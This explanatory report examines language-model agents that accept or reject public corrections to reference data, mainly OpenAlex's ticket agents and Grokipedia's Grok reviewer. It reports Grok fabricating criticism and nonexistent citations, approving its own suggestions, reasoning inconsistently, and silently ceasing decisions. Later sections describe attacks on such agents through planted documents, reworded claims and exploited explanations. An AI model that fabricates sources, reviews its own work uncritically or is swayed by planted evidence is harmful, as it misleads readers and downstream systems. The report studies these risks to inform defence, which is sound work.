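# Language model agents as unattended gatekeepers of public reference data

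## What does a language model gatekeeper do, and where is one in use?

A gatekeeper agent is a language model system that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a reference work or database. It uses the same kind of model that runs chatbots, and it is called an agent because it has tools to open web pages, run searches and write to a database. The reference data it controls includes encyclopedia entries, map listings, bibliographic records and other material that people and computer systems consult as settled fact.

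Many collections of this kind invite corrections from the public. Someone who finds a mistake sends in a submission, which is a proposed change with evidence for it, and the operator decides whether to publish it. Editors and volunteers traditionally made these decisions. Since about 2025, some operators have handed some or all of them to language models, largely because submissions arrive faster than their staff can read them. A decision is unattended when it takes effect before any person has looked at it.

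A gatekeeper can fail by publishing a wrong change (a false acceptance) or by refusing a correct one (a false rejection). Any operator can eliminate one kind of failure by ignoring the other. For example, an agent that refuses every change never publishes a new falsehood, but it also never removes an old one. In reference data, a false acceptance is usually worse because other databases copy the record, while a false rejection leaves the record as it was.

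### The path of one correction

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, has published an unusually clear description of such a system. The index covers roughly 322 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Open access*. Software assembles it by inference, taking records from Crossref (a registry of identifiers for scholarly publications), the medical index PubMed and university repositories, then matching and deduplicating them. Errors can enter at every stage and spread to those who use the data. The California Digital Library, which was reviewing the tools it uses for discovery and business intelligence, announced a systemwide pilot in the University of California's *Exploring Open Research Information Infrastructure* (2026).

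Anyone can report an error in OpenAlex by filing a ticket, an ordinary support message with no form to fill in. According to OpenAlex's *Overview* of the process, AI agents review every report. When they can, they turn the report into a precise change to the database, check the change against the evidence and apply it. Otherwise they escalate the report to a person. In April 2026, OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) still listed "semi-automated ticket solving with AI in the loop" among the projects for the coming quarter. By August, the help pages described the agents as the normal way to handle reports.

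The same overview includes an example of a good ticket. The submitter gives the identifier of one paper in the journal *PeerJ*, says that OpenAlex lists it as closed although it is free to read on the publisher's site, links to it, and asks OpenAlex to mark it open. OpenAlex contrasts this with a hopeless ticket, whose submitter complains of many errors about a university without naming any. An agent can act on the good ticket in minutes, and the ticket shows clearly where a submitter has influence and where a submitter does not.

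The agent first has to turn the message into a change that a database can carry out, specifying the record, the field, the old value and the new one. At this point, all its information comes from the submitter, who picks the record, describes the fault and proposes the remedy. Even honest submitters often propose the wrong remedy. OpenAlex's *AI curation guide* estimates that roughly four in five complaints about a wrong institution on a researcher's profile misdiagnose the problem. In those cases, the affiliation printed on the paper is correct, but the paper belongs to a different person. If the agent followed the request and cut the link between that printed affiliation and the institution, it would damage every other record with the same affiliation text.

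Next the agent fetches the cited page, which the submitter chose and in some cases also wrote. In the model ticket the page is on the publisher's site, which OpenAlex can find for itself from the paper's identifier, so the submitter has little room to mislead. The agent then needs a test for whether the work is open. OpenAlex's *Fixing data errors* gives reporters one to use. A work is open if a reader can view the full text without a login, a payment or a new account, on a legal site such as the publisher's or a trusted repository. A "PDF" button that leads to a paywall, an article that is free only to registered users, and a copy on the pirate library Sci-Hub all look like open access but fail this test.

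A more careful agent also searches for evidence beyond what it was given. For open-access status, OpenAlex's ordinary software already consults good independent sources: the Directory of Open Access Journals, the publisher's own page and the repositories where authors deposit copies. The submitter does not choose the search results, but a determined one can influence them by putting pages on the web beforehand and wording the submission to suggest search terms. OpenAlex's help pages describe the ticket agents' check only as verification against the evidence, so it is unclear how far the agents look beyond the submitted link.

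Then the agent reaches a verdict and, in a well-designed system, writes down its reasons. The submitter has no hand in this step except through the text that the model has already read, which may be most of what it has to go on. Even the model ticket calls for some judgment here, because "open" is not one of the values OpenAlex stores. A free article is "gold" or "diamond" if the whole journal is open access, depending on whether the journal charges authors a fee. In a subscription journal the same free article is "hybrid" if the publisher has attached an open license and "bronze" if not. The agent therefore has to work out a value that the reporter never mentioned. (For this paper the answer is gold, and a sample record printed in *OpenAlex API*, a guide for programmers, already shows it as gold, so the ticket is best read as an illustration and not as a live error.)

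Finally, the system publishes the change, refuses it or escalates it. A record in OpenAlex links to the best free copy of the work, and for tickets of this type OpenAlex's *Works* tells submitters that the address they supply "is the fix". The submitter's evidence can therefore become the published data. OpenAlex ranks copies on a publisher's site above copies in repositories, which limits the damage from a false acceptance when a publisher's copy exists. When none exists, a false acceptance could send readers to a page the submitter chose. OpenAlex names one ground for escalation, which is a report that points to a bigger bug, such as a repository whose contents OpenAlex has failed to collect. That ground depends on the size of the fault, so it does not cover a small, tidy correction with doubtful evidence.

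### How many corrections are wrong

In its own tests, OpenAlex found that about half of the corrections users submitted were themselves wrong. About half of the reports of wrong open-access status, the most common kind of ticket, are also mistaken. OpenAlex attributes these mistakes to reporters opening articles from inside a university network, where a paywalled paper looks free because the library has already paid for it. An agent ought to handle this mistake well, since it would encounter the paywall when running on a server without a library subscription.

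The proportion matters a good deal for how one reads any claim about a gatekeeper's accuracy. Let *w* be the share of submissions that are wrong, *a* the share of those wrong submissions that the agent accepts, and *r* the share of right submissions that it refuses. The share of published changes that are wrong is then

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose an agent accepts a tenth of the wrong submissions and rejects a tenth of the correct ones, so that *a* and *r* are both 0.1. With OpenAlex's mix, where *w* is 0.5, one published change in ten is wrong. If someone floods the agent with bad submissions until *w* reaches 0.9, half of what it publishes is wrong, even though its error rates haven't changed. These error rates are invented; OpenAlex's help pages give none for the agents themselves.

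Another reason for caution is that OpenAlex's figure provides no information about submitters who prepare deceptive evidence to pass the agent's check. Such submitters raise *a* as well as *w*, whereas people who misread a paywall make an honest mistake that the agent discovers as soon as it opens the link.

Researchers who want to correct their own OpenAlex profiles use a self-serve process separate from tickets. Under the rules in OpenAlex's *Authors*, a researcher first claims the profile with a verified university email address, a login to ORCID (a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier), or a link to a page that shows the account's email address. A page that the claimant could have made alone, such as a personal website or a LinkedIn profile, does not count. The researcher can then add and remove works, and the changes usually take effect within two days. The main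 safeguard is a check on the researcher's identity, whereas a ticket agent checks whether the change is true. Researchers may also have their own AI agent make the corrections, in which case the model acts for the submitter rather than as a gatekeeper. A librarian or co-author who wants to fix somebody else's profile has to file a ticket, which the gatekeeper agents review.

### Other divisions of labour

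OpenAlex lets agents accept or refuse suggested changes, and the online encyclopedia Grokipedia has also put a model in charge of suggested edits. Other operators give the model a narrower role.

On Google Maps, language models filter the changes users suggest to place names, opening hours and phone numbers. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) announced that Google's Gemini models now block suggestions that violate its policies before they go live. A year earlier, *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) described a model, trained with Gemini's help, that looks for suspicious edits to business profiles. In its example, a café can change its name from "Zoe's Coffee House" to "Zoe's Cafe", but a sudden change from café to plumber would not pass. The example concerns whether an edit is plausible on its face and doesn't mention supporting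 documents, so the task differs from weighing a citation.

Google automates because of the volume of edits. Users suggested 80 million updates in 2025, and Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits. The share of edits blocked can't be calculated from these figures, because the 80 million may well include only updates that got through. Samantaray reports over a billion reviews shared by users and also over a billion published, with a further 292 million blocked or removed, so the total for shared reviews may exclude blocked ones too. Samantaray credits "AI models and expert analysts" together, without saying how many of the 79 million blocks a model decided alone. Gemini's refusals before publication are unattended, but the system as a whole is only partly so, because people handle some of the abuse and verified owners now receive alerts about important edits to their profiles.

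Foodnoms, a nutrition-tracking app with a database of more than 660,000 foods, has human moderators decide whether to accept its language models' suggestions. Its staff at first reviewed every entry by hand. As the volume grew too large, they added automatic approval for entries that passed eight fixed checks, including one for extreme numbers. This was the only unattended approval in the database, and it used no language model. The checks held back many valid entries, because foods such as oils and protein powders have extreme nutrient values, and they could not handle corrections to existing foods. Foodnoms' *AI-Assisted Moderation* describes the replacement, which went live in January 2025. One assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o examines each submission in context and labels individual fields as changed, doubtful or rejected. Another merges conflicting submissions about the same food into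 a single record. Moderators see these suggestions beside the original data and make the decision. Foodnoms chose human oversight because the models still made occasional mistakes. In the first weeks, moderators updated 2,655 foods using 10,346 contributions, with tens of thousands still waiting.

On the social network X, bots write and humans act as the gatekeepers. X's Community Notes are short corrections that appear under misleading posts, and since September 2025 software has been able to write them. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that eight official bot accounts produced between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible to the public each day. X does not see how a developer's bot arrives at its notes, but a note is published only if users who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. These raters stopped some plain errors, including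 a note written during Donald Trump's second term that said his presidency had ended in January 2021. The process is therefore not strictly unattended, although an unpublished note can still do harm. In October 2025 a bot drafted a note that wrongly dated a video of that month's No Kings protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which has since been deleted.

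### Who would want to alter the records

Many wrong submissions are honest mistakes, as OpenAlex's campus readers show. Others come from people who gain from the error, and businesses are the most familiar example. In 2024 Google removed more than 10,000 listings run by a group that impersonated real locksmiths, took over unclaimed business profiles and overcharged callers. Leader reports that Google also sued the group. A map listing brings in customers directly, so whoever controls its phone number can make money from it immediately.

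People have a less obvious interest in changing entries about themselves. OpenAlex calculates the citation figures on a person's profile from the works attached to it, so adding someone else's well-cited paper improves them. Institutions can gain in the same way. OpenAlex warns that wrongly adding an affiliation "fabricates output" for a university and is harder to spot than wrongly removing one. Political actors care about names, dates and descriptions. Google gives social and political commentary as its example of the edits that Gemini now blocks, and the false note about the Boston video spread widely because of a political dispute.

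Bettors are the newest group and have the most precise motive. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, users stake money on whether an event will happen, and the rules name a published source that settles the question. In November 2025, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* (the town is Myrnohrad) relied on the daily map of the war in Ukraine by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The answer would be yes if any part of one particular intersection turned red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

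The intersection did turn red, and the market paid out, although Russia had not taken the town. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users had put $1.3 million into the market, and some who backed the unlikely outcome stood to make as much as 33,000 percent. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on November 17, acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15–16, Eastern time, and said that the think tank had removed it before the next day's work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* gives an earlier time for the false advance, just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which would be early that morning in Washington. On November 18 the institute took one researcher's name off its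 list of map creators. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had lost his job, but the institute would not confirm this. The public case that the edit was made for the sake of the bet rests largely on its timing.

An insider made this edit and no agent approved it, so it isn't evidence of how well gatekeeper agents perform. It does show that a false record can be profitable even if it is soon corrected. The institute fixed its map within hours, but ISHR's *Someone already bet on your life* notes that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. A bettor who got a false change past an unattended agent could likewise keep the winnings even if a person removed the change the next morning.

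The institute has said it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps, and it now marks the map to show whether the day's changes are final, but the betting has continued. In April 2026, people had bet more than $500,000 on whether the same map would show Russia holding the train station in another Ukrainian city, Kostyantynivka, according to a Guardian report quoted by Freethought Blogs (2026). That month, France's national weather agency filed a formal complaint over suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected spikes in the Paris temperature. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget (Allyn, 2026). If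 someone did heat the first sensor, they corrupted the measurement that fed the published record and did not alter the record directly. Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* describes how bettors have also pressured reporters to confirm or deny events, and news articles are among the first things a gatekeeper agent would accept as proof.

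## What happened when Grokipedia let a model decide on edits?

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on October 27, 2025, as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, wrote some of the articles and copied or adapted others from Wikipedia. The site had roughly 885,000 articles at launch and over 6 million by August 2026. Readers cannot edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grokipedia logged these decisions in public, so outsiders could collect them in large numbers. This makes Grokipedia the fullest public case of a gatekeeper agent.

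### From launch to self-editing

To suggest a change, a reader highlights text, clicks a button and summarizes the change in a form. New wording and supporting sources are optional. Hart (2025), in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, found no sourcing or style guidelines for contributors and many jumbled requests. A suggestion starts as "in review", becomes "approved" or "rejected", and ends as "implemented" if the change goes into the article. A log on each article shows each suggestion, the decision and Grok's reasons.

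Accounts differ on when this began. Hart dates it to version 0.2, which xAI released on November 21, 2025. But on November 17 the LSE Impact Blog (2025) had already described a "suggest an edit" feature and complained that nobody could tell how it worked. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) collected 13,116 suggestions by 4,506 authors, dated from launch day to November 24. Only 104 fell between November 4 and 13. The researchers think xAI may have restricted the feature to some contributors for a time, or that the system may have recorded those days' suggestions late. xAI seems to have tried the feature at launch and opened it fully with version 0.2. By early December the site's counter showed 22,319 approved edits, though Hart could not find out what most of them were.

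Grok soon became the main contributor as well as the reviewer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research partner of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), gathered edits from the site's live feed between October and January. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and overtook those from people, making up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on daily news and trending topics on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. The median decision in the Tow Center's data took roughly three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026).

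A model that reviews its own proposals can still filter some of them. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok suggested adding the refusal to her article, then rejected the suggestion because it would give too much space to a minor personal conflict. Factual errors are harder to catch than unsuitable material, because whatever leads a model to propose a false statement may also lead it to approve one. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion.

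### The rewrite, the halt and the return

On March 14, 2026, xAI appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia in bulk, which damaged the log of suggested edits. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted, and many of those passages no longer existed. The software changed the status of suggestions that Grok had accepted months earlier to rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." For the actress Prunella Scales, the Tow Center's archive holds ten approved suggestions from launch week. The site now lists nine of them as rejected, although DiResta and Robertson found their content apparently still in the article. An audit log has to preserve past decisions, but these changes could be detected only with an outsider's copy. The live feed the Tow Center had used to build that copy stopped working sometime between January 12 and March 5.

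Grok then stopped deciding on suggested edits. DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Robertson, of Stanford, noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a plain, easily sourced fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. It joined a queue of identical suggestions from other readers, some pending since the day after the sale. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24, the day they came in, but had not decided on any submitted since. Suggestions for a second-division football club's entry were just as stuck as those for the entries of the best-known politicians.

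To see how widespread this was, the two researchers used the site's search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages containing a given word. They searched for the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles and got over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. None had been accepted or refused in the previous three months. The articles seemed frozen too. Of roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after April 24, none showed a change to its main text.

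xAI gave contributors no explanation. The system seems to have wound down from the inside, since Grok's own accounts stopped suggesting edits in stages between March and mid-April, before readers' suggestions began to pile up. DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of junk, partly because 97 percent of all suggestions carried a label for factual updates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, as a false update could presumably carry the same label. The approvals on ChatGPT's entry on the last day are more persuasive, because an overwhelmed reviewer would probably have slowed down first.

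By August 2026, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. People were still submitting about 216 a week, or only about 3,000 over the 14 weeks of the halt. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog must have built up before April 24, so the fast median decision time may have left out a large group of suggestions that Grok never decided.

A stalled gatekeeper has the same effect as one that rejects every correction. People whose biographies contained false statements had nobody to ask for a fix, and other systems kept using the frozen text. In an analysis that DiResta and Robertson cite, the marketing software company Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems by March 2026, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. The Grokipedia citations appeared most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

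*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that updates resumed in late September. Version 0.3 followed on September 30 with a redesigned home page, and Grok was again carrying out readers' requests. It is unclear whether Grok ever went back to the 13,002 requests that were waiting. Writing on November 2, Adair found that the site displayed readers' requests and their outcomes but still revealed much less than Wikipedia, which shows every change and details about the editor who made it.

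### What the acceptance rates mean

The two main sets of figures differ, most visibly on how many of the suggestions came from Grok.

| | CJR, using Tow Center data | DiResta and Robertson |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | Launch to summer 2026 |
| Where the edits came from | The site's live feed | Logs of 34,519 pages, found through search suggestions |
| Grok's share of suggestions | More than three-quarters | 57.8% |
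| Share accepted | 70% of human suggestions, two-thirds of Grok's | 76.5% of factual edits before the halt |

Neither source explains the gap in Grok's share. The months when only people sent suggestions account for little of it, since removing those roughly 3,000 suggestions from the total of 225,496 would raise Grok's share by less than one percentage point. The timing of Grok's own activity probably matters more. CJR's figure seems to describe the period after the December surge, while the later study averages over the early weeks, when people sent most of the suggestions, and the spring, when Grok's accounts were becoming less active. The choice of pages may also matter. The live feed covered the whole site, whereas DiResta and Robertson started from the most-viewed pages for each title word. If people mostly suggest edits to pages on famous subjects, that method would pick up more of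 their suggestions and fewer of Grok's.

The approval rates are also hard to compare. If DiResta and Robertson counted verdicts as the site now shows them, they counted some approvals as refusals because of the relabeling in March, and the original approval rate was higher than 76.5 percent.

A larger problem is that an acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, and neither source reports checking which suggestions were true. DiResta and Robertson describe the logs as a mixture of real corrections, spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically, without saying how much there was of each. If 30 percent of human suggestions were wrong, an agent that accepted 70 percent of all suggestions could have accepted only the right ones and published no errors. It could also have accepted every wrong one, in which case 43 percent of the changes it published would be false. If half the suggestions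 were wrong, as OpenAlex found for its own tickets, the agent would have accepted at least 20 wrong suggestions out of every 100 submitted, and at least 29 percent of its published changes would be false.

Comparing Grok with human reviewers does not solve this problem. On the programming site Stack Overflow, users review one another's suggested edits and reject about one in six, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026). Grok rejected a larger share of the suggestions it received from humans, but that could be because it was stricter or because the suggestions were worse.

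### A true correction refused and then accepted

The best-documented individual case of how Grok weighed evidence concerns Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter. In January 2026, Savage wrote on his blog that Grok had made up criticism of him in his Grokipedia entry and cited articles that did not exist. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes what happened when a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont tried to get the entry corrected. She said she was an experienced Wikipedia editor and had already suggested over 100 edits to Grokipedia.

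Her first request pointed Grok to the blog post and asked it to confirm what Savage said and make any needed corrections. Grok refused, saying that the request named no specific change and went beyond the highlighted text, which was only the heading of the controversies section. It also said that the only evidence was a blog that the article's subject had published himself, possibly to counter criticism, and that it "lacks independent verification." Grok added that outside searches had confirmed no errors.

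Savage suggested trying again with an additional source that could disprove a specific claim. The entry said that a *National Review* writer, in an article of August 4, 2020, had accused Savage of quoting selectively, in a July 30 *Times* article, from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. Neither article existed, and the plea agreement did not exist until August 19. Savage had actually criticized the *National Review* writer, over other matters. His new source was a Justice Department press release showing the date of the agreement. Belmont cited it along with the same blog post and narrowed her request to this passage.

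Grok deleted the passage. It called the blog "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article," although it had previously treated Savage's authorship as a reason for doubt. It also dated the press release to around August 2020 and concluded that a detailed article before the plea was "unlikely." The release supported a stronger conclusion, because nobody could have quoted on July 30 from an agreement that did not yet exist.

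Savage thought the first refusal was reasonable as a general policy, and much of it was. A request to fix whatever is wrong gives a reviewer little to check, and people have obvious reasons to deny criticism of themselves. A careful human editor might also have changed their mind after an official document supported part of the denial, but would have said that the blog was still a weak source and that the press release was the reason for the change. Belmont changed the scope, evidence and wording together, so the case cannot show which of them changed the outcome.

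The correction was true, so Grok was wrong to reject it at first and right to accept it later, but its reasons for the two decisions were inconsistent. Its reasoning for the acceptance is still worrying, because its stated ground for trusting Savage's blog would also apply to a denial published by someone with a real scandal to hide.

The case also shows how hard it can be to prove that something never happened. Someone correcting the date of a battle can cite a history book, but Savage had no equivalent source, since newspapers don't record which articles they never ran. He was lucky that the invented story depended on a document with a known date. Without it, the best evidence would have been a search for the supposed articles. The *Times* archive would almost certainly contain any article the paper published on July 30, so finding none would be strong evidence against the claim. An empty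 search would be much weaker evidence against a private conversation, which might leave no public trace.

In its first verdict, Grok counted the lack of outside confirmation against the correction, when the missing articles should have counted against the existing text. An agent could avoid this mistake by checking whether the disputed passage has a source it can open, and removing the passage if it doesn't. The person requesting the deletion would then not have to prove anything.

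Hart found a similar inconsistency on Musk's own page. A user asked for verification of a statement linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok refused at length, calling verification unnecessary. Grok then accepted a similar request with different phrasing and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. Hart mentions no new evidence with the second request, so the wording may have made the difference, although one pair of requests cannot show how often this happens. This matters because submitters can get another chance at acceptance by rewording a refused request. Contributors also disagreed about the name and pronouns of Musk's transgender daughter, and because Grok decided on their suggestions piece by piece, the article ended up with a confusing mixture.

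### Editors and sources compared with Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, anyone can usually change an article directly, and others can undo the change or dispute it in public. Almost a million people edit it each year, according to CJR. Grokipedia had far fewer contributors. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people made 42.6 percent of all human requests, nearly 40,000 in total, while more than half of contributors made only one. The most active person submitted over 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages. These people may simply be diligent, and no one has shown that they were trying to mislead Grok, but a few people's interests could shape a large part of the encyclopedia without any other contributor's agreement.

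Contributors to the two sites also chose different subjects. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site during the same four weeks. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on news, such as the death of Dick Cheney and the election of Zohran Mamdani, while Grokipedia's concentrated on Musk and his companies, Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. The researchers also scored each page by the range of other pages its editors worked on, and found only a weak relationship between the two sites' scores (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). They warn that four weeks just after launch may not be typical. If the pattern held, Grok would have reviewed a disproportionate number of suggested edits on subjects that attract people with an agenda.

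Grok's rewriting also concentrated on contested subjects. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia articles that had many references or whose editors had recently undone one another's work, and more likely to leave the most popular articles unchanged. The rewritten articles usually kept the overall account of who did what to whom, but the tone sometimes changed. The opening sections on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and several other Republican politicians contained more praise than Wikipedia's. Hadad and colleagues did not test whether either encyclopedia was accurate.

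Hadad and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found Grokipedia relying more than Wikipedia on non-academic or less reliable sources. In November 2025 the fact-checking site PolitiFact looked at passages that Grok had added to Wikipedia's text and found misleading or opinionated claims, missing references, and citations that did not support the statements attached to them. For instance, the article on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added a line about her father's death in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. Comparing the two dates would have caught the mistake. A model that makes errors like this in its own writing may well miss them in a reader's submission, although writing and reviewing are different tasks and nobody has tested how closely the failures match.

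### What worked

While the system was running, someone who spotted a mistake could often see it fixed within minutes, and the logs contain many real corrections. Grok also rejected some persistent bad requests, including repeated attempts, found by Hart, to understate the Holocaust death toll. Wikipedia had dealt with the same risk by limiting who could edit its corresponding pages.

It also helped that Grok gave reasons, which Savage and Belmont used to write a better request. Savage then continued alone and eventually got most of the invented claims fixed or deleted. He hesitated because Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, but decided that correcting outright falsehoods through a reviewer was different. Without a reviewer that answered him directly, he would have had to find someone else willing to do the work.

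DiResta and Robertson criticize Grokipedia but describe many of its articles as thorough and well structured, and they think an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more people and events, particularly with humans involved. Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, reaches a similar view after reading about himself on both sites. His Wikipedia article is 700 words long and has no errors, but it dwells on trivial events and includes no criticism of his work. His Grokipedia article is 5,600 words long and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. It has 32 errors, only seven of which seemed to be details Grok had made up. A separate Grokipedia entry merges him with a baseball player of the same name.

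Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Grok found details about him in obscure places online, and he argues that it can add context and balance that Wikipedia's articles lack. Savage's experience shows the risk of asking a model for balance. The invented articles in his entry supported criticism of him, and he believes Grok made them up because it was trying too hard to find fault from a conservative point of view.

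## Can fabricated evidence persuade an agent that checks it?

Grok removed a false passage about Charlie Savage after deciding to trust his blog, which happened to be right. A dishonest submitter could write an equally confident post, or make up a news report or scientific paper to support a false change. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tested how language models handle fabricated sources. The models often accepted these sources, even when they could search for other evidence. None of the teams tested a gatekeeper agent, so their figures may not apply directly to one.

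### Lies that contain no instructions

Much of the research on protecting agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its operator. Schlichtkrull (2025) argued in *Attacks by Content* that attackers don't need to give the agent instructions. An attack by content misleads an agent with false or slanted information alone.

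One of his examples is an agent looking for cheap airline tickets. A website could command the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, but developers can train a model to notice commands in web pages. The website could instead offer a ticket for £100 and promise to refund 90 percent of the price after three days. The agent should probably take the offer if the promise is true, but if it is false, the website has cheated the agent's user without giving the agent any commands.

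A filter that looks for commands won't catch the refund offer, which contains none. Studying the text more closely doesn't help much either, because a false statement can have the same wording and style as a true one. Schlichtkrull notes that even human experts do no better than chance at detecting deceit this way. The operator can't tell the agent to disregard what documents assert, because it would then never accept a true correction.

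Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking, an established research field with its own software and test sets. The agent would pick out the claims worth checking, search for evidence for and against them, assess the reliability of the sources, reach a verdict and explain it. To see whether this could help, he wrote 60 scenarios with a model's assistance. In each, a research agent had found a false document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Each of the 19 models he tested included between 62 and 98 percent of the documents. When he added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source, eight models included none, and the others included at most 32 percent.

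These results show that models can use a correct fact-check when they are given one. Finding one is harder, and Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems judged only 60 to 65 percent of real-world claims correctly. Because all 60 documents were false, the test could not measure how many true documents the models would have discarded after the same kind of warning.

### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

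Fact-checking software can itself be attacked. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted false documents in the collections that the software searches. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wording of the claim. None of these attacks required access to the system's internals. In all three studies, an attack counted as successful if the fact-checker gave the wrong verdict, and in the two that planted documents, the verdict had to switch between "true" and "false".

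| | What the attacker controlled | What the researchers tested | Success rate | Earlier attacks, same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1% of the evidence available on each claim | DEFAME and InFact, running on GPT-4o-mini | 42% and 46% | 34% and 36% for the best one |
| Wu and colleagues | One to five short passages in a large collection | 11 models and 4 search methods | 86% on average; 65% for commercial models that also saw genuine evidence | About 11 points lower on average for the best one |
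| Ou and colleagues | The wording of the claim | HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME | 19% to 31% | 4% to 12% |

DEFAME and InFact are research systems that break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. He et al. illustrate the benefit with the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a fake statement from Connery's friends that he wrote it, but an agent that also asks where the story first appeared will discover that it came from a satirical website.

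The experiments support this for attacks aimed at the claim as a whole. When planted documents equaled 8 percent of the genuine evidence, the best earlier attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against a simple fact-checker, but only 42 percent against DEFAME and 45 percent against InFact. A newer attack by He and colleagues splits the claim, as DEFAME and InFact do, and plants evidence for each part. It succeeded 64 percent of the time against DEFAME and 60 percent against InFact, nearly as often as against the simple system (66 percent).

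Splitting a claim into separately checked statements can give an attacker more places to intervene. Suppose a true correction contains five statements, and the agent must confirm all of them before publishing. Someone who wants to block the correction needs to spoil only one check. If planted evidence spoils each check with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of blocking the correction is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Getting a false correction accepted is harder, because the planted evidence must get every false statement confirmed. With three false statements and the same probability for each, the chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But a skilled liar would change one detail and leave the rest true, which raises the chance to one in ten. These probabilities are invented, and a real attacker would coordinate the planted documents, so the checks would not fail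 independently.

Narrow questions also tend to have fewer genuine documents that answer them, so a planted one has less competition. The fact-checker's explanations also help the attacker. He and his colleagues read the explanation for each original verdict and planted more documents on the points that had decided it. When they spread the documents evenly instead, the attack's success rate against InFact fell from 46 to 34 percent. Grok's published reasons helped Savage and Virginia Belmont write a better request, and those reasons would be just as useful to someone trying to make false evidence more convincing.

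Wu and colleagues' average of 86 percent needs a caveat, because their highest rates came from runs in which they planted five passages and the model read only five. Since the planted passages nearly always reached the top of the search results, those models probably saw very little genuine evidence. In a fairer test, where the model read ten passages, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on about 38 percent of claims when one passage was false and 68 percent when five were, averaged across four sets of claims. Even 38 percent is a lot for one short passage among ten, and each passage cost about a cent to produce. The success rate against agents that could search repeatedly and rephrase their queries rose from between 37 and 65 percent to between 88 and 94 percent as the researchers planted more passages.

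Rewording the claim was less effective, but any submitter can do it without publishing a web page. Ou and colleagues used unusual synonyms, indirect references and irrelevant details, and had software and human reviewers check that the meaning had not changed. DEFAME's accuracy fell from 78.7 to 53.7 percent on a set with almost equal numbers of true and false claims, where guessing would score about 50 percent. OpenAlex's agents already have a partial defense, because they turn each ticket into a precise database change. If the agent searches using only that standard form, most of the odd wording disappears. The model that does the conversion still has to read the original, so it could make a mistake at that step instead.

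### When the submitter supplies the document

A submitter has an easier task than the attacker in most of these experiments, because a submitter can attach a fabricated document instead of planting it where the agent might find it. Two studies came closer to this situation.

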